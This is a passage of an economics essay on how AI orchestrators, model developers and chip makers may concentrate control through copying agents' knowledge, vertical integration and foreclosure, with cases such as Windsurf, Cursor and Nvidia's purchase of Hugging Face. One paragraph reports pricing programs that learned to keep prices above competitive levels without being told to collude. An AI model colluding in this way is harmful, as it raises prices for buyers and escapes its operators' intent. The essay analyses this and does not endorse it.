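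An orchestrator that does this has absorbed B's knowledge without absorbing B. B's owner still has its other customers and can still refuse to produce a table that names individual van buyers, but the operator no longer needs its consent. The substitute has learned how B makes tables, but unless the training examples included refusals, it has probably not learned what B's owner would forbid. By using the substitute, the operator also loses a separate party that might have stopped a bad instruction.

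Copying can also reduce the amount of knowledge worth copying. In the earlier example of a developer and an operator, the developer held the asset, earned 6 from each unit it invested, and so invested 6. Suppose the operator can now learn enough from the logs to earn 4 by itself from each unit the developer invests. Every improvement the developer makes then strengthens both companies' bargaining positions. The developer earns (8 + 4 − 4) ÷ 2, or 4, from each unit, so it invests only 4. The net value falls from 36 to 30, the same as when neither company could use the asset alone.

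Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out the problem of knowledge being taken without agreement, because the parties in it choose the owner together at the start. A manager who gives up her knowledge can therefore ask to be paid for it, whereas an orchestrator may have copied an agent's knowledge from logs without asking.

An agent's owner can partly protect itself by returning only finished tables and forbidding customers to train on them, though it would struggle to prove that a customer had broken this rule. Knowledge can also leak from the customer to the agent's owner. Barrera and Waldman (2019) argue that firms, especially in high-tech industries, sometimes integrate vertically to avoid sharing proprietary information with suppliers. To get the best tables from B, the orchestrator might have to explain what next month's report will say, and B's owner also works for competing publishers.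 The orchestrator can avoid that risk by using one of its own copies, even if B does the job better.

### Evidence from shops, trucks and factories

Companies were moving local decisions to the centre long before they had language models. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built a system at headquarters that forecast each shop's customer numbers and set when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and from 1991 a system called Retail Link generated each store's orders automatically. Central managers decided what every store would stock.

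Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give both cases as early examples of their theory. The cases show that software can replace a local manager's judgement, but they offer less evidence about the boundary of the firm. Walmart owned its stores before and after the change, so decisions moved within one company. Retail Link also gave live sales data to Walmart's suppliers, which remained separate companies.

Broader figures fit the theory but don't test it. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, more in sales than in staff. But large firms can spread the cost of software over more sales, which would produce the same pattern even if no local knowledge had moved to the centre.

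Trucking is a better test, because a new device changed what companies could observe and surveys recorded who owned the trucks. American trucking companies use both employed drivers and *owner-operators*, who own the trucks they drive. An owner-operator has good reason to avoid wearing out his engine. But by custom he can refuse a return load, and he can leave with his truck if he dislikes the terms. In the late 1980s, companies began installing on-board computers that recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use, which let them check how carefully an employee drove.

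Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) compared census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The share driven by owner-operators fell from 14.6 to 10.1 per cent. Baker and Hubbard grouped the trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance, and found that groups with more on-board computers had moved further towards employed drivers. They estimated that the computers accounted for a quarter to a half of the fall.

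Companies did not install the computers at random, so something else might have caused both changes. Baker and Hubbard therefore repeated the analysis using only the differences in adoption that came from the type of cargo, and the estimated effect became larger. When they used simple changes in ownership shares for all 3,676 groups, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. But nearly half of those groups had no owner-operators in either year, so the owner-operator share could not fall in them. Fuel records give some further support. On long hauls, trucks with the simpler recorders got an extra 0.29 miles per gallon when driven by employees and 0.13 when driven by owner-operators, as one would expect if monitoring made employees drive more carefully.

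The computers gave companies another way to get the careful driving that ownership had encouraged, without copying what drivers knew about roads or customers. This mechanism is narrower than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's, but it affects refusal in the same way. An employed driver who rejects a load can quit, but he can't take the truck with him. An orchestrator that reads an agent's logs may be able both to monitor the agent and to copy what it knows.

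Better information can make firms smaller as well as larger. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make versus Buy in Trucking*, studied whether companies shipping goods used their own trucks or hired a carrier. On-board computers that recorded data for monitoring drivers favoured companies' own trucks. Functions that reported a truck's location and let dispatchers and drivers exchange messages favoured hired carriers, because they helped carriers keep their trucks full. Better monitoring thus led to larger firms and better coordination to smaller ones, although Baker and Hubbard leave open whether this holds outside trucking. The coordination result is awkward for a theory in which better coordination favours central ownership. The carriers coordinated loads for many customers without belonging to any of them, much as B extracts data for many publishers.

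A company that owns both a parts plant and an assembly plant often doesn't send parts from one to the other. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) found that about half of the upstream plants such companies own in the United States reported no shipments to downstream plants in the same firm. They suggest that firms own successive stages of production mainly to share intangible inputs, which would include managers' know-how.

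Ownership still affects where goods go. Atalay, Hortacsu and colleagues found in *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (2019) that owning one more establishment in a destination's postal area raised shipments there as much as a 40 per cent cut in distance would. According to the abstract, the effect was larger in industries that use a lot of information technology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such technology makes ownership unimportant.

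If firms integrate mainly to share know-how, AI could either encourage or discourage integration. A company has a new reason to buy a supplier if it can copy the supplier's know-how only after the purchase. If it can instead copy the know-how from logs, or rent a model that already has it, it has less reason to own the supplier.

The evidence on AI itself is less directly about who makes decisions. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's discussion published with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, cites a 2025 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals working with AI matched the performance of teams without it in an innovation challenge. Like the finding that AI start-ups employ fewer people, this suggests that a given job may need a smaller staff. It doesn't show whether the remaining staff have more freedom to decide, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig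 name the effect of AI adoption on decision-making within firms as a subject for future research.

### Where central control works badly

Delay is the simplest obstacle to using local knowledge at the centre. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive, and trading firms place their programs next to the exchange to save milliseconds. Such delays don't matter for a monthly report on vans. Even where they do matter, an orchestrator may not need an independent agent to make decisions locally. It can put a copy of itself next to the exchange, and that copy will react as quickly as an outsider's agent would.

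Rare cases give independent specialists better protection. Suppose one price list in 500 has an unusual layout that an extraction agent must learn to recognise. The van report's operator sends B 40 lists a month, so its records gain about one example a year. If B's owner has 50 customers of that size, it sees four examples a month. A substitute trained on the operator's records would handle ordinary lists well but keep failing on the unusual ones. If it saved $300 a month in fees but its extra errors cost $200 a month, the operator would take 30 months to recover a training cost of $3,000, instead of ten months without those errors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink as AI systems get better at learning from a few examples.

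Copied knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and a log records only past circumstances. If a tenth of C's remaining correct notes became wrong each month, only about 28 per cent would still be right after a year. Helper D, the freelance analyst, is even harder to copy. A model could learn her style and perhaps her reasoning from her old chapters, but not what a dealer will tell her on the telephone tomorrow. The orchestrator has to keep paying whoever collects this kind of knowledge or find its own way to collect it.

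Contracts between machines will also remain incomplete. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI agents create new situations for each other, so even agents with better foresight may never be able to predict every case. An agent that meets an unforeseen case may therefore need the right to decide what to do. A copy could hold that right on the orchestrator's behalf, but under property-rights theory an independent owner should hold it when its investment matters more than the orchestrator's. Privacy law may also stop knowledge from moving to the centre, by limiting the purposes for which a company can use the data its agents handle.

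Goldfarb's main objection is that knowledge can also be copied outwards. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-explain knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in a manual. An AI that could do what headquarters does would let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make local ownership workable where it was not before, but they still expect central ownership to do better when the units depend heavily on each other.

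Their reply assumes that close coordination favours ownership. Goldfarb mentions online platforms such as Shopify, which provide payments, logistics and analytics to sellers that remain independent. The model with many units has little room for such arrangements because, short of an agreement among all of them, headquarters deals with only one unit at a time. Suppose it could also coordinate any group of independent units that had already joined. An independent unit would then share in most of the coordination gain, and applying the Shapley value as before, with no limit on what headquarters can process, gives the condition

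λ > 1 + α*N*(*N* + 1)/2.

For two units this is still 1 + 3α. For ten units with an α of 0.5, the threshold is 28.5 instead of 1.6. Central ownership could still be better below that threshold if headquarters' own investment were important enough, but the managers' incentives would no longer be a reason for it. Whether a capable centre should own many units therefore depends heavily on whether it can coordinate them without owning them.

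Sellers on a platform still depend on the company that runs it, much as Hydari and Muzaffar's specialists depend on an orchestrator's operator. Goldfarb also says his more hopeful prediction depends on wide access to AI and continued competition between models. A restaurant owner who can rent headquarters' skills from only one company depends on that company instead of on headquarters.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include this prediction in their evidence for centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally mean radical decentralisation. An economy of such companies might have many more firms than today's, with far fewer people inside each one who could object to a decision.

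## What vertical integration predicts for concentration of control

A billion-dollar company with one employee would have to buy nearly everything it needed from suppliers. If it ran on a single rented AI model, the model's supplier could suddenly put it out of business, and statistics on the number and size of firms wouldn't show this dependence.

Economists study such relationships in work on *vertical integration*, which means bringing successive stages of production, such as those of a supplier and its customer, under one control. They have mostly studied its effect on prices, but their findings also help analyze *concentration of control*, meaning how few independent decision-makers can direct or refuse a given share of activity, whoever formally owns it.

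### One mark-up instead of two

Vertical integration can benefit buyers even when it joins two monopolies. Suppose one company is the only supplier of a model and another is the only seller of agents that run on it. Demand for the agents is *P* = 10 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* the number sold, and neither company has any costs.

If the supplier charges *w* for each unit, the seller earns most by selling (10 − *w*)/2 units. The supplier then earns *w*(10 − *w*)/2, which is highest when *w* is 5. The seller therefore buys 2.5 units at 5 each and resells them at 7.5 each. A merged company would sell 5 units at 5 each.

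| | Separate companies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 2.5 | 5 |
| Price to buyers | 7.5 | 5 |
| Total profit | 18.75 (supplier 12.5, seller 6.25) | 25 |
| Buyers' gain (what the units are worth to them, minus what they pay) | 3.1 | 12.5 |

The separate companies do worse because each adds a mark-up and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Economists call this double marginalisation. Joseph Spengler used it in 1950 to argue that competition law should not treat a merger between a supplier and its customer like a merger between two rivals.

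Companies can often get the same benefit by contract. If the supplier charged a fixed fee of 15 and nothing per unit, the seller would choose a price of 5 and keep 10 after the fee, so both would earn more than before. AI developers partly do this when they offer large customers a lower price per unit in return for a commitment to spend. Prices fall with either a contract or a merger, but only the contract leaves two companies that can each refuse to deal with the other. The benefit also depends on both companies charging a mark-up beforehand. If ten agent sellers compete so hard that they barely cover their costs, buying one of them removes almost no mark-up.

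### The Chicago argument and two replies

The usual objection to vertical mergers is that they lead to *foreclosure*, where the merged firm denies or worsens a rival's access to a supplier or to customers. In the 1950s Aaron Director and other economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist gains nothing this way, and Robert Bork popularized the argument in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978).

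Suppose many identical sellers compete in the example, so they add no mark-up. The supplier charges 5, the sellers resell at 5, and the supplier earns 25, the most anyone can earn from these buyers. If it bought one seller and cut off the rest, it would still earn 25. According to the Chicago argument, a monopolist that moves into the next stage must therefore do so because it can do the work more cheaply.

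The argument needs several conditions to hold:

- The next stage is competitive.
- Customers use the input in fixed proportions, so they can't use less of it per unit when its price rises.
- The monopolist can set whatever price it likes, and each customer can be sure of the terms that the others get.
- No customer is likely to become a competitor at the monopolist's own stage.

Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole, in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990), examined what happens when customers can't see each other's terms. Suppose the supplier has two customers, both sellers. It would like to sell 2.5 units to each, so that the price is 5 and each seller can pay it 12.5. But once one seller has paid, the supplier can earn more by selling the other 3.75 units. The market price drops to 3.75, the second seller's income rises to 14.1, and the first seller's falls to 9.4. The first seller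 foresees this and won't pay 12.5. In equilibrium each seller buys 3.33 units, the price is 3.33, and the supplier can collect at most 22.2.

If the supplier buys one of the sellers, an extra sale to the other would hurt its own subsidiary, so it refuses to supply the other. The supplier then earns the full monopoly profit of 25, and the price to buyers rises from 3.33 to 5. Foreclosure is profitable here because it lets the supplier use monopoly power that it previously had only in theory.

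Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop, in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990), studied what happens when one of several competing suppliers merges with a customer. Suppose competition drives two suppliers' prices down to their costs, which are zero. Two agent sellers buy from them, and each seller's unit sales equal 10 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Each charges 3.33 and makes a profit of 22.2. One supplier then merges with a seller and stops supplying the rival, which lets the other supplier raise its price. If that supplier charges the rival 0.5 per unit, the rival's price rises to 3.60 and the merged company's to 3.40. The merged company's profit rises to 23.1, and buyers pay more for both products.

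This strategy is fragile. If the remaining supplier charged 2, it and the rival would together earn only 21.1. They would do better to merge too, which would return everyone to the original prices. At 0.5 they together earn 22.3 and have no reason to merge, so the threat of a second merger limits the harm. David Reiffen also objected in 1992 that the merged company would be tempted to undercut the remaining supplier and win back the rival's business, so it needs a way to commit to not selling to the rival.

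### Evidence from petrol, television and soft drinks

In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade surveyed the evidence and found that, in most studies, the vertical arrangements companies chose for profit were also good for consumers. Lafontaine and Slade had not expected any particular conclusion and were somewhat surprised by how favourable the results were.

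Some American states banned oil refiners from running petrol stations. Michael Vita estimated that the bans raised petrol prices by about 2.6 cents a gallon, whereas they should have lowered prices if integration harmed drivers. In cable television, Tasneem Chipty found that operators with their own channels tended to leave out rival channels. Despite this foreclosure, customers seemed no worse off overall. Lafontaine and Slade concluded that competition authorities should have to show that a vertical arrangement is harmful before they challenge it.

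Later work has made this conclusion less secure. Gregory Crawford and colleagues (2018) studied American cable companies that owned regional sports channels. They estimated that consumers gained from this ownership on average, but that the owners had good reason to withhold the channels from satellite competitors. Federal rules made most owners share, but owners in Philadelphia and San Diego used a loophole to refuse.

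Fernando Luco and Guillermo Marshall (2020) studied prices after Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought many of their bottlers, some of which also bottled Dr Pepper. The parent companies' own drinks became about 1 per cent cheaper, as one would expect when a double mark-up disappears. Dr Pepper's drinks still carried two mark-ups, and the same bottlers now charged slightly more for them. Johannes Boehm and Jan Sonntag (2023) used records of which companies supply which others, and found that a customer was more likely to lose a supplier that merged with the customer's competitor than one that merged with an unrelated company.

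Marissa Beck and Fiona Scott Morton (2021) reviewed this literature again and found the results too mixed to support a general presumption that vertical mergers help consumers. Their reading seems safer, though the older survey is still right that harm is far from certain. Nearly all of these studies measure prices, sales or product range. A merger can have good results on all three and still leave one fewer company able to refuse a request.

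### Model developers that also sell agents

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and also supply models to independent coding tools that compete with them. The Chicago conditions fit this market poorly. Several developers offer good models, so the market is closer to the one Ordover, Saloner and Salop described than to a monopoly. A coding tool can send easy jobs to a cheaper model, so it doesn't use any one model in fixed proportions. Large customers also have individual contracts that others can't read.

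Customers can become competitors too. The coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. A developer that looks only at this year's revenue would keep selling to such a customer, but one that looks further ahead might stop. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002 how a monopolist can gain by excluding a company now to keep it from entering the monopolist's own market later.

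Whether a cutoff is immediately profitable depends mainly on where the users go. Suppose 1,000 users of an independent tool rely on a developer's model, and the developer earns $10 a month from each of them. It earns $25 a month from each user of its own agent. Cutting off the tool costs the developer $10,000 a month, so it comes out ahead only if more than 400 of those users move to its own agent. If the tool also offers two other good models, most users will probably stay with it.

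A developer can also put pressure on a rival without cutting it off. Suppose running the model for one user costs $8 a month, rival tools pay $18 for the same use, and the developer sells its own agent for $20. A rival that matches this price has $2 to cover engineers, support staff and profit, while the developer has $12. European law can treat such a *margin squeeze* as abuse of a dominant position. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), where the company had no antitrust duty to supply its rivals. A low retail price may also result from the integrated developer charging one mark-up instead of two, which benefits buyers, so the same figures can fit either a squeeze or a gain from integration.

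Foreclosure can also work through customers. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents that shop on people's behalf could be systematically biased towards certain marketplaces. Fewer buyers would then see competing sellers' products.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf, a start-up, made a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In spring 2025 news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May without giving Windsurf direct access. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had also withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for older Claude models, with less than five days' notice.

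Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered a discount on Google's Gemini.

Windsurf lost its main supplier because of a planned merger with OpenAI, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire Mohan and some of his colleagues. Cognition, another company that sells coding agents, bought the rest of the business and announced that Windsurf's users had full access to Claude again.

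Cursor was much larger when it faced the same problem. SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and partnered with Cursor in April. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* describes a clause under which SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee. In June, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor, and it completed the purchase on 14 August.

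OpenAI gave notice two weeks later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. The statement accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought that company, and says he admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), his admission concerned *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another.

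OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed. It said that Cursor would get no new models before then, which ruled out Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still have reached the models through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic, whose models served a large share of Cursor's users, promised to add computing power for them.

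OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. When 12 November came, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

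OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI, as SpaceX reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

The August decision looks more like a defence against distillation than the usual kind of foreclosure. Few of Cursor's users would have moved to Codex, since the decision affected only 5 per cent of the traffic and they could reach the same models in other ways. Fear of distillation also explains why the December agreement covers outputs. But OpenAI competes with Cursor and had spent a year in court against Musk, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted.

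In both cases the supplier reacted to who was buying its customer, so the customer's access was at risk even if it had done nothing wrong. Cursor had eleven weeks' notice under its contract and an owner with computing power to sell, whereas Windsurf had a few days' notice and little to offer. Joining a larger group can therefore make an independent company harder to cut off, which is a reason to give up its independence.

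### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Developers use Hugging Face to find and share millions of models and datasets, many of which also run on other companies' chips. A hostile owner could make those chips less convenient to use, or rank its own products higher in the search results.

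The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October 2026 Reuters report that relies on two unnamed people. The questions are part of a broader investigation that began several years ago. Officials have also explored whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia had licensed. The inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing, and the department may take no action.

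Nvidia promised, through its then chief executive Jensen Huang, to keep Hugging Face open to every chip and cloud provider. Huang resigned in November, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026), and an interim successor now runs the company. In early December, Nvidia still aimed to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

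Grossman and Hart's theory gives a reason to give such promises less weight, since Nvidia would still hold the residual control rights. The promise would be more reliable if the department made it a condition of the merger, because a court could then enforce specific terms, such as a ban on charging more for models that run on other chips.

### Counting who can shut off whom

Competition authorities usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Ten firms with 10 per cent each give an index of 10 × 10², or 1,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, so this market looks safe by that standard.

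But suppose seven of the ten rely on one supplier that can shut them off. Counting the seven as one firm raises the index to 70² + 3 × 10², or 5,200. The equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is 10,000 divided by the index, falls from ten to 1.9.

The example is extreme but plausible. Klein and Wieczorek forecast unbundling, but they accept that model developers and cloud companies may still end up in winner-take-most markets. The usual concentration index for agent companies could then fall for years while more of those companies came to depend on the same supplier.

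A central supplier also has an advantage over anyone it deals with. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that it can withhold access to a whole network, whereas each member can withhold only what it owns.

The recount is fair when a firm can't replace the supplier before it runs out of money or customers, and the supplier can single it out. The questions about absorption help test this, especially whether the firm could refuse a request and survive. Even then, the power to shut a firm down is narrower than the power to run it. The supplier may not know how the seven set their prices, and it can't threaten to cut them all off over every small disagreement without losing most of its revenue.

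The recount overstates concentration when switching suppliers is easy. If four of the seven could move to another supplier within a week, only three should be counted together, and the index is 30² + 7 × 10², or 1,600.

| Firms that could not replace the supplier in time | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 5,200 | 1.9 |

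An analyst who knew only Cursor's suppliers would have misjudged both whether to count it as one firm with OpenAI and whether to count it as one with SpaceX. Cursor bought from OpenAI, but the two should have been counted separately when OpenAI handled a twentieth of the traffic. Cursor and SpaceX should be counted together because SpaceX owns Cursor, whether or not users notice any difference.

Open-weight models can also make the recount too pessimistic, because nobody can withdraw a model that a firm has already downloaded. They help only if they are close enough in quality and the firm is free to use them. UA.News reports that two US House committees found Chinese open models close to the leading ones in performance, and saw no competitive American alternative at the right price. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out the Chinese models because of geopolitical risks,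 and the committees proposed banning them from federal contracts. Firms that sell to the government may therefore be unable to use these models as substitutes.

Market shares can understate the concentration of control even when no supplier is involved. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software in 2017. Two stations with different owners may compete less than their ownership suggests if they use similar software. The recount wouldn't capture this either, since neither station depends on the other.

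A single index also works poorly when a firm has several suppliers. If the firm can use either of two models, neither developer can shut it down on its own, but if it needs a particular model and a particular chip, either supplier can. Adding a necessary supplier therefore gives one more company the power to stop the work without giving the firm any more freedom.

### From economic to political control

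The number of independent firms could also fall suddenly. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, treat firms as bundles of capabilities that can merge when their capabilities work well together. As capabilities become useful in more industries, a small further change can replace many specialised firms with a few very broad ones. These firms grow by finding more partners worth buying, whereas the giant firm in Imas, Koh and Legg grows because its agents coordinate well.

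A standard result about random networks shows why such a change can be abrupt. Draw a link between any two firms that would gain by merging, and suppose the links fall at random among a large number of firms. The largest connected group then depends on how many links the average firm has:

| Average number of profitable partners per firm | Share of all firms in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Close to 0% |
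| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

When firms average fewer than one potential merger partner each, chains of mergers soon end, but just above that average a single chain can reach a large part of the economy. Real mergers are not random, and a connected group won't necessarily become one company, because each purchase costs money and may need approval. Still, steady improvement in AI need not produce a steady rise in concentration, so a regulator that waited for a clear trend might act too late.

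Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that when AI centralises economic power, political power may become centralised too. They add that people may then have less reason to invest in their own skills. Their condition for central ownership to be efficient leaves out both effects, so an arrangement could meet it and still be bad for a democracy.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a change in the law would be worth $100 million to an industry, and lobbying for it would cost $20 million. Each of ten equal firms would gain $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. A firm with 70 per cent of the industry would gain $70 million, so it would pay. A supplier to seven of the ten firms could also gain enough to pay for the campaign if it could capture most of their gains by raising its prices.

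Companies don't have to merge to act together. Uber and several competing platforms jointly paid for most of the campaign behind Proposition 22, the California measure that exempted their drivers from the state's employment law. Ten separate firms with the same interest can sometimes raise the money for a campaign as easily as one. Keeping firms independent protects against such joint action only when at least some of them have different interests.

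More generally, a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power. If new competitors can enter easily, even a firm with 60 per cent of sales can't raise its price for long. The merged monopolist in the opening example sold twice as much as the separate companies had, and charged a third less.

This reply works better for prices than for politics. A company that handles half of a country's business correspondence at cost might earn little, but the government would hesitate to quarrel with it. A small company that controls one irreplaceable component may have a lot of market power and hardly any political influence. The economic evidence on vertical mergers therefore can't settle Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's political claim, for which there is less direct evidence.

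Law can also limit integration. A government may block a purchase, require a company to supply its rivals on fair terms, as the American rules on sports channels did, or order it to sell a business. These powers work only if governments are willing to use them, and concentrated political influence might weaken that willingness. According to NDTV, the investigation of Nvidia began under Joe Biden and has continued under Donald Trump, who has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, although there is no sign that he is involved.

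The National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) reports that on 3 September the European Commission adopted new guidelines on the ways dominant companies may not exclude competitors. The guidelines do not cover excessive prices, so a supplier that keeps serving every rival but charges them very high prices may fall outside them.

Six days later, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block a dominant hotel-booking platform from buying a flight-booking company. The purchase would have raised the platform's market share by less than 1 per cent, but the court accepted that it could still entrench the platform's dominance. By the same reasoning, the Commission could object to a dominant model developer's purchase of a small agent company, even if it hardly changed the usual index of concentration.
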